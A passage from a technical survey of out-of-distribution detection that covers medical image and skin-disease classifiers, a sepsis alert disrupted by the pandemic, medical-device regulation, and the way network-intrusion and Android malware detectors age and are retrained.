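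Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, studied a network that turns a plain CT scan into an imitation of one taken with contrast dye, which could spare the patient an injection. None of the training scans contained a stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open. The test scans with and without stents came from the same outside collection, so recognising a new data source would not have been enough to tell them apart.

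The team found that disagreement between repeated runs of the network can help identify scans with stents. It reliably revealed severe errors in how the network drew the blood vessel but was poor at ranking images that were already good. The test included 1,575 image slices with stents, but they came from only 18 patients, so the evidence is weaker than the number of slices suggests.

### Diseases held back from training

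Researchers can imitate a new disease by removing a known one from the training data. Roy, Ren and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), using photographs from 17 clinics in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 most common skin conditions as known and another 199 as rare. They divided the rare conditions into three separate groups, with 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test.

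The common and rare cases came from the same clinics and the same types of camera, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the equipment. The task is close to what a dermatologist would need, and the scores are much lower than for misdirected images.

| Method | AUROC | Correct diagnosis of common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, no rare conditions in training | 0.681 | 69.1% |
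| Softmax score, no rare conditions in training | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One extra class for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| A separate class for each rare condition | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| Separate classes and a penalty for confusing common with rare | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Five networks of the last type, with two kinds of pretraining | 0.830 | 76.3% |

Outlier exposure, which had worked well with web photographs, hardly helped here. Giving each rare condition its own class helped more, because the network no longer had to group rashes, nail diseases and tumours into one "unknown" class. The OOD score is the sum of the probabilities of all the rare classes. If the network assigns 30% to one rare condition, 25% to another and 45% to eczema, the score is 0.55, even though eczema is the most probable single answer. A new condition can therefore get a high score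 by slightly resembling several rare classes, even if it doesn't match any of them.

The penalty needs a small weight. At ten times the weight used in the table, the AUROC fell to 0.713 and the network diagnosed only half of the common cases correctly.

Detection improved as the number of rare conditions in training increased. The AUROC was 0.731 with 17 conditions, 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that adding still more would help. It probably would, but the last 17 conditions raised the AUROC by only 0.007.

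The difficulty persists with newer methods. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.910 on NCT-CRC, a collection of bowel tissue images, but only 0.733 on Skin40, a collection of skin disease images. FPR95 on Skin40 was 74.5%.

In *DBMF*, Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026) compared their method with 11 others on images from inside the digestive tract. They trained only on images of normal findings and parts of the anatomy, and treated images of diseases and treatments as unfamiliar. Their method combines the Mahalanobis distance with a score for how well the image matches the names of the normal classes. It had the best AUROC on both collections, 0.946 on Kvasir-v2 and 0.858 on GastroVision, which has more classes. On GastroVision, a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal images would also have accepted 52% of the abnormal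 ones.

This problem differs somewhat from the dermatology one, because a model trained only on healthy tissue has to detect abnormalities, while the skin model has to detect diseases other than the 26 it was trained on.

### Patient records and a sepsis alert

Hospitals also use models that take tabular data about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether uncertainty scores could be used to detect unfamiliar patients in such data. It used clinically meaningful groups of patients as outliers, and almost none of the scores gave convincing results.

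Part of the problem is that ReLU networks can grow more confident as inputs move further from the training data, as Hein and colleagues proved. If a laboratory changes its unit for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, every value becomes about 88 times as large. A network may then become more confident in its predictions, although a simple limit on the values in each column would catch this error.

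Some changes alter what inputs mean without making them look unusual. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert from the software company Epic that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was giving false alarms. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

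Hospitals outside Michigan had the same problem. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the same model at 24 US hospitals and found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, although the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

An OOD detector might not have helped much. A feverish patient with a fast pulse was a familiar input before the pandemic, and each record could have looked normal on its own. The change was visible in the number of alerts per patient, which hospitals can count every day without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Someone still had to compare the alerts with those diagnoses to find out whether the extra ones were wrong.

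### Referral to a clinician

The usual response to an alarm in medicine is to pass the case to a specialist. The dermatology results show how much work this could create. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 800 with one of the 26 common conditions and 200 with a rare one, roughly the proportions in the study's data. The best detector had a false positive rate of 61.4% at a true positive rate of 95%.

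If this means catching 95% of the rare conditions, the clinic refers 190 patients with rare conditions and 491 with common ones, 681 in all. Specialists would then still see more than two thirds of the cases. If it means accepting 95% of the common conditions, the clinic refers only 117 patients, but 123 patients with rare conditions get a diagnosis that can't be right.

The same system diagnosed 76.3% of common conditions correctly, so it would misdiagnose about 190 of the 800 patients who have them. That is nearly as many patients as have a rare condition. A clinic therefore also needs to refer familiar cases when the model is unsure of the diagnosis.

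A clinic can flag as many cases as its specialists can review. If they can review 100 of 1,000 cases, the software sends them the 100 most suspicious, and the number of errors they find depends on how well it ranks the cases. The specialists should also check a few randomly chosen cases that the detector accepted, because otherwise the clinic won't learn what the detector misses.

When a case is referred, a specialist who sees the model's confident answer along with the alarm may be inclined to agree with that answer. These calculations leave out this risk, which would be lower if the specialist looked at the image before seeing the answer.

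### What regulators require

US and EU rules for medical software concern the intended inputs, the evidence that the software works on them, and what the manufacturer does after release. They do not require a particular OOD detector or set a minimum detection rate.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe the device's inputs, test the device on the relevant groups of patients and types of equipment, and plan how to detect a decline in performance. Such guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must by law report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices.

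The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can, for example, retrain the model for a new scanner and release it without a new application, provided that the model passes the tests in the plan. This suits shifts that a manufacturer can foresee, but not unknown diseases, because a plan can't specify tests for them.

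In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices in use throughout the devices' lifetime, and to report serious incidents. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Manufacturers must make the system resilient to errors and faults, keep records of its operation, and let the people who oversee it spot anomalies and override its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

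The AI Act also makes hospitals partly responsible. An organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that buys a new scanner would therefore have to consider whether its existing models still work on the scanner's images.

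## Unfamiliar inputs in cyber-security

People who write malicious software (malware) or break into networks respond to detectors, unlike diseases, which do not change in response to a retinal model. If a detector blocks an attack, the attacker can change the attack and try again.

Harmless inputs change quickly too. Employees install new programs, companies move their services to other servers, and app developers release updates every week. Security teams therefore see unfamiliar inputs all the time, and most of them are harmless. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *CADE* that a detector trained only on normal traffic relies on that traffic covering every normal case, and that changes in harmless traffic can easily make it fail.

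### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators hardly used machine learning to detect intrusions, although it worked well in recommendation systems and in software that reads printed text. They argued that learning systems are good at finding things similar to their training examples. An online shop can use millions of past purchases to predict which book a customer might want next. A detector for new attacks has no examples of them, so it has to learn what normal traffic looks like and treat everything else as suspicious. Its errors are also more serious, because an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, while a poor book recommendation does little harm.

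Le, Srivatsa and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models*, replied that researchers had since developed methods specifically for detecting OOD inputs. They added that manufacturers were using machine learning to find defects on car assembly lines, where errors are also costly. They suggested that OOD detection may help identify zero-day attacks, which defenders have not seen before, but they did not test this. The assembly line is also a weak comparison, because manufacturing defects, unlike many attacks, are not designed to escape detection.

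### Attack families held back from training

One way to test this reply is to remove every example of one attack family from the training data, much as the dermatology study held back rare skin conditions. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) did this with a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network flows recorded on five days in 2017. Its attack families include port scans (which look for open entry points), password guessing, and denial-of-service attacks (which overload a server).

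Zaro trained four detectors on harmless flows and five of the six attack families, then measured how many flows of the sixth family they caught. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless flows. The table gives averages over the six families. For the last column, Zaro trained the detectors on the earliest 70% of the flows in each family and tested them on the latest 30%.

| Detector | Known attacks caught | Held-back families caught | Held-back families, later traffic |
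|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 100.0% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% | not tested |

These results support Sommer and Paxson. The four detectors are ordinary classifiers, but Zaro also tried two detectors trained only on harmless traffic and one that rejects flows with a low maximum softmax probability. None of these three closed the gap. Zaro cites earlier detectors by Sarhan and colleagues that recognised most unseen attacks but failed on groups of attacks with features very different from those of the known attacks. A classifier can thus miss an attack because the attack is unusual, which is the reason an OOD detector should flag it.

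The test on later traffic also shows that harmless traffic changes quickly. Thresholds set for 1% false alarms on the earlier flows produced 1.4 to 1.6% on the later ones, although all the flows came from the same five days. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, that would mean 4,000 to 6,000 extra false alarms daily.

A study from January 2026 reports much better results. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, use known attacks to learn what harmless traffic looks like. Their network, CLAD, turns each flow into a point $z$ on a sphere. The distance between two points is $d(z,z') = (1 - z\cdot z')/2$, which is 0 for identical points and 1 for points on opposite sides. For each harmless flow $i$, training minimises

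$$\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{j}\, d(z_i,z_j)^2}_{\text{other harmless flows}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{k}\,\big(1-d(z_i,z_k)\big)^2}_{\text{known attacks}}$$

The first term of the loss draws harmless flows together, and the second moves them away from known attacks. The OOD score is $-z\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the centre of the harmless flows, and a high score means the flow is unfamiliar. The loss isn't specific to any one kind of attack, so new attacks might also end up away from the centre.

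Wilkie and colleagues used Lycos2017, another corrected version of the 2017 recordings, with about 1.8 million flows. They held back two attacks: Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection, which sends database commands through a website's input fields. The table shows the share of harmless flows that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of attack flows. It also shows the average AUROC for the two held-back attacks. DUAD and DAE-LR are autoencoders trained only on harmless traffic.

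| Detector | False alarms, known attacks | False alarms, Heartbleed | False alarms, SQL injection | AUROC, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 0.02% | 0.73% | 0.33% | 0.997 |
| DUAD | 25.3% | 1.9% | 21.9% | 0.936 |
| DAE-LR | 21.4% | 0.08% | 34.4% | 0.889 |
| Siamese network | 0.13% | 32.6% | 0.65% | 0.845 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.10% | 99.4% | 0.55% | 0.534 |

CLAD was the only detector in the table that did well on both held-back attacks, but on each attack a simpler detector did about as well or better. The ordinary classifier did almost as well as CLAD on SQL injection, probably because its training data still included two other attacks on websites. Heartbleed was more clearly new, and DAE-LR detected it with fewer false alarms than CLAD, even though its training data included no attacks.

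The Heartbleed result also rests on very little data. Zaro left Heartbleed out because the cleaned dataset had only 11 Heartbleed flows. With 11 flows, a detector has to catch all of them to reach 95% detection, so the false-alarm rate depends on the flow that is hardest to detect. Zaro's test covered six whole families but did not include CLAD, so it is unclear how CLAD would perform on them.

In a further experiment with two other held-back attacks, Wilkie and colleagues measured how far flows lay from the centre of the harmless traffic, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average distance was 0.004 for harmless flows, 0.043 for the held-back attacks and 1.92 for known attacks. The held-back attacks were so close to harmless traffic that CLAD could separate them only because the harmless flows formed a very tight cluster. A small change in harmless traffic might therefore cause many false alarms.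 Wilkie and colleagues leave tests on other networks and against adaptive attackers to future work.

Language models have not eliminated the problem of false alarms either. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (Jamshidi, 2026) describes a system for networks of connected devices in which four software agents propose an explanation of the traffic, vary it, check it and decide whether to raise an alarm. The system detected 87.9% of zero-day attacks, but it also raised false alarms on 6.8% of harmless flows, or 68,000 per million.

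### How malware detectors age

A malware detector decides whether a program is harmful, usually from properties of the file. Much malware belongs to families of closely related programs, often modified copies of one another. If researchers split a collection at random into training and test sets, nearly every family ends up in both. The detector may then learn from programs that appeared years after the ones it is tested on. In service, it can learn only from past examples and must classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained.

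*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that such splits inflate results on Android apps. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) uses 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The main detector, Drebin, is a linear classifier that uses properties such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls.

Drebin had an F1 (precision and recall combined) of 0.85 when apps were split randomly into training and test sets. When Kan and colleagues trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, its F1 was 0.47. Its monthly scores averaged 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. A neural network with the same inputs did better in the second year, but its four-year average was almost the same.

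For a test to be realistic, the training apps have to be older than the test apps, and the harmless and malicious apps have to come from the same period. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can succeed by recognising outdated system functions, without learning anything about malicious behaviour. The share of malware in the test also has to match the share among apps in use. Raising the share in the test from 10% to 90% increased the same detector's F1 from 0.47 to 0.53.

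Other kinds of file changed more slowly in the same study. A detector for Windows programs had an average F1 of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF documents had 0.97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware changes more slowly because Windows itself has longer development cycles. Ten weeks may be too short for PDF files to change much.

### Rejecting doubtful classifications

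A detector makes more errors as time passes, so a developer can have it reject doubtful cases and pass them to an analyst. Transcend, a system from 2017, uses conformal p-values to decide which cases to reject, but compares each app only with earlier examples of the class the detector chose. Suppose the detector Drebin classifies an app as harmless, and only 30 of 1,000 known harmless apps looked at least as doubtful. The p-value is about 0.03, so Transcend rejects the classification if the threshold for harmless apps is 0.10.

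The usual guarantee on false alarms holds only if new apps come from the same source as the old ones, and here they do not. Transcend instead treats a low p-value as a sign that the source has changed.

In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) developed a successor called Transcendent. The original method retrains the detector once for every training example, which they estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. The fastest version of Transcendent instead sets aside part of the training data for comparison, and took 11.5 hours. They chose thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of apps in calibration.

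Two of the three versions of Transcendent kept F1 on accepted apps above 0.8 for two years, while Drebin without rejection became worse than guessing within a year. Rejection rates rose as the detector aged and averaged about 26 apps a day. In those two versions, Drebin would have missed every malicious app that Transcendent rejected. Some rejections may still have been unnecessary, because the rejected apps may have included harmless ones that Drebin would have classified correctly, which F1 ignores.

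The size of the benefit is uncertain and evidently depends on details of the set-up. With the fastest version, Barbero and colleagues raised the average F1 over four years from 0.44 to 0.76. Kan and colleagues used the same type of evaluator with Drebin on an almost identical collection and raised it only from 0.50 to 0.54, while rejecting about 20 apps a day. After increasing the share of malware in the training set, they reached 0.56 with fewer than 8 rejections a day.

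Drebin's p-values can also miss new malicious apps. They measure doubt by how close an app lies to the boundary between harmless and malicious, so one that lies well inside the harmless region gets a high p-value and passes. To catch it, a detector would have to measure how much the app resembles known examples.

### Distance to known families

CADE, from Yang and colleagues, detects malware from unfamiliar families. They argue that ordinary distances become unreliable when a program has thousands of measured properties, so CADE learns a distance from labelled examples. It trains an autoencoder to compress each program's properties into a short vector. An extra term in the loss draws the vectors of programs from the same family together and pushes those from different families apart, up to a fixed distance.

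Known families vary in how tightly they cluster, and the OOD score takes this into account:

$$A(x) = \min_i \frac{\big|\,\lVert z - c_i\rVert - m_i\,\big|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

Here $z$ is the program's code, $c_i$ is the centre of family $i$, $m_i$ is the median distance of its members from the centre, and $\text{MAD}_i$ measures how much those distances usually vary. CADE flags a program as unfamiliar if it scores above 3.5. For example, if a family's members typically lie 2 units from its centre and the MAD is 0.5, a program 5 units away scores 6 for that family, so CADE flags it unless it scores 3.5 or less for another family. If the MAD were 2, the program would score 1.5 and CADE would not flag it.

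CADE detected families held back from training with an average F1 of at least 0.96 on Android malware and on network attacks recorded in 2018. A security company also supplied 20,613 malicious Windows programs from 395 families. After training on 10 families, CADE had an F1 of 0.95 in a test with 160 families it had not seen. However, F1 depends on the share of test programs that come from new families. If that share were nine in ten, a detector that flagged every program would also score 0.95.

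These malware tests are also narrower than the Android tests above. All the company's programs were malicious, so CADE only had to distinguish new families from known ones. A team that screens all incoming software also has to separate new malware from new harmless programs, and both may be far from every known family.

*MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, December 2025) describes a related method. The system converts malware files into images, computes features from them, and represents each known family as a sphere around its average features. It treats a file as familiar if its distance from at least one centre is within one standard deviation of the usual distance. A second network then combines this result with the image and an ordinary classifier's prediction.

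The AUROC for unseen malware was between 0.837 and 0.911 on five public datasets. On one of these datasets, MAD-OOD scored 0.906, compared with 0.846 for the best of eight other methods and 0.611 for the maximum softmax probability.

Several details make these results hard to trust. According to the abstract, the spheres need no OOD data in training, but the training and validation data described for the experiment include samples from the OOD set. One table gives 0.940 as the false positive rate on a dataset, while another gives the same number as the true positive rate. Two of the competing methods have AUROCs of 0.209 and 0.247, far worse than guessing, so their scores may have been read in the wrong direction. The limit of one standard deviation is also strict. If distances within a family were normally distributed, about 32% of its members would fall outside the limit.

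### Old attacks as substitutes for new ones

Researchers already know about the attack family they hold back from training, and may have chosen the measurements with such attacks in mind. In the network datasets, the held-back attacks also come from the same network and the same few days as the training data. After deployment, these conditions may not hold for a new attack, which may make it harder to detect.

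Other new attacks may be easier to detect, because attackers often reuse old tools. Zaro also tested known attacks after changing properties such as timing and packet size within limits. The four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of them, far more than they caught of the held-back families. Developers sometimes use such altered attacks as substitutes for zero-day attacks, which can greatly overstate how well a detector catches new attacks. The detection rate for a new attack can fall anywhere between these results, or below both, depending on how much the attack shares with known ones.

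Splitting data by date avoids choosing which malware family to hold back. The test then contains whatever appeared next, including new families, new versions of old ones and new harmless software. The fall in Drebin's F1 from 0.85 to 0.47 is therefore better evidence of how a detector ages than a high score on a few held-back families, although the newest apps in that test are from 2018.

The network recordings are about as old, and errors in them affected earlier results. Later researchers found systematic mistakes in how the original CIC-IDS2017 grouped packets into flows and labelled those flows. Zaro still had to remove 384,774 flows, about 18%, from the corrected version because they were exact duplicates or had the same measurements as flows with a different label. Duplicates make a test too easy if one copy is in the training set and another in the test set. Zaro also found the gap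 between altered and unseen attacks in a 2018 dataset, so it does not come from a fault in one collection.

Combining collections can create another artefact. The original test of Transcend used one set of Android apps for training and another for testing, so the detector could have reacted to differences in how researchers gathered the apps. (OD-test exposes the same problem with images.) Barbero and colleagues compared how often each app property occurred in the training and test malware. By their measure, the difference was 697 in the original test and averaged 190 in their own data, where the apps came from one source and changed gradually.

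No public dataset includes an attacker who adapts to the detector under test. Such an attacker can make inputs look familiar, so good results on held-back families, which nobody designed to evade that detector, do not carry over to this case. The image search described earlier suggests how much performance could drop, since it made one distance-based detector far worse than guessing. The altered attacks in Zaro's test provide some evidence of robustness, but only for attacks already familiar to the detectors.

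### Labelling and retraining

Attacks and harmless software both keep changing, so detectors need regular retraining, and someone has to label the new examples. Kan and colleagues measured how much labelling helps. Each month, they took the apps that the detector Drebin classified with the least confidence, added them to the training set with the correct labels and retrained Drebin. The table gives the average F1 over four years and the labels per day, which are calculated from the published totals.

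| Apps labelled each month | Labels in four years | Labels per day | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 14 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 34 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 138 | 0.79 |

Labelling the first 1% of apps produced almost half of the possible improvement. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand, so it could label a quarter of the apps in the test but not all of them. However, the test used a small sample from a collection of more than 22 million apps. If a company received 50 times as many apps as in the test, it would have to label 68 a day to cover just 1% of them.

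Retraining improved Drebin more than rejection did in this study. Labelling 20,127 uncertain apps and retraining on them raised the average F1 to 0.71, while rejecting 29,391 apps without retraining raised it to 0.54. An analyst who examines a rejected app also produces a label that can be used for retraining. CADE helps the analyst by identifying the few properties that most distinguish a flagged program from the nearest known family.

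As in a clinic, the queue should also include a random sample of accepted cases, because a new malware family that the detector confidently classifies as harmless would otherwise never reach an analyst. Attackers may submit programs to influence later training, so analysts have to check the labels before using them for training.

The time available for labelling depends on the task. An app store can hold back a suspicious app until someone has examined it. A network operator usually can't delay traffic for hours, and a detector that needs the complete record of a connection can raise an alarm only after the connection has ended. The analyst then has to limit the damage and label the attack for the next version of the detector.

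Labels from antivirus programs are easier to get but take time to become reliable. Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if none of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, flagged it, and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 9% of the full collection, which probably made the test easier. They also cite earlier work showing that some malicious apps are first labeled harmless and that labels become stable after about a year. Drebin's average F1 fell from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.50 in the three months after the first year. A team that waits for stable labels will therefore retrain too late, so analysts have to label at least some of the newest programs.
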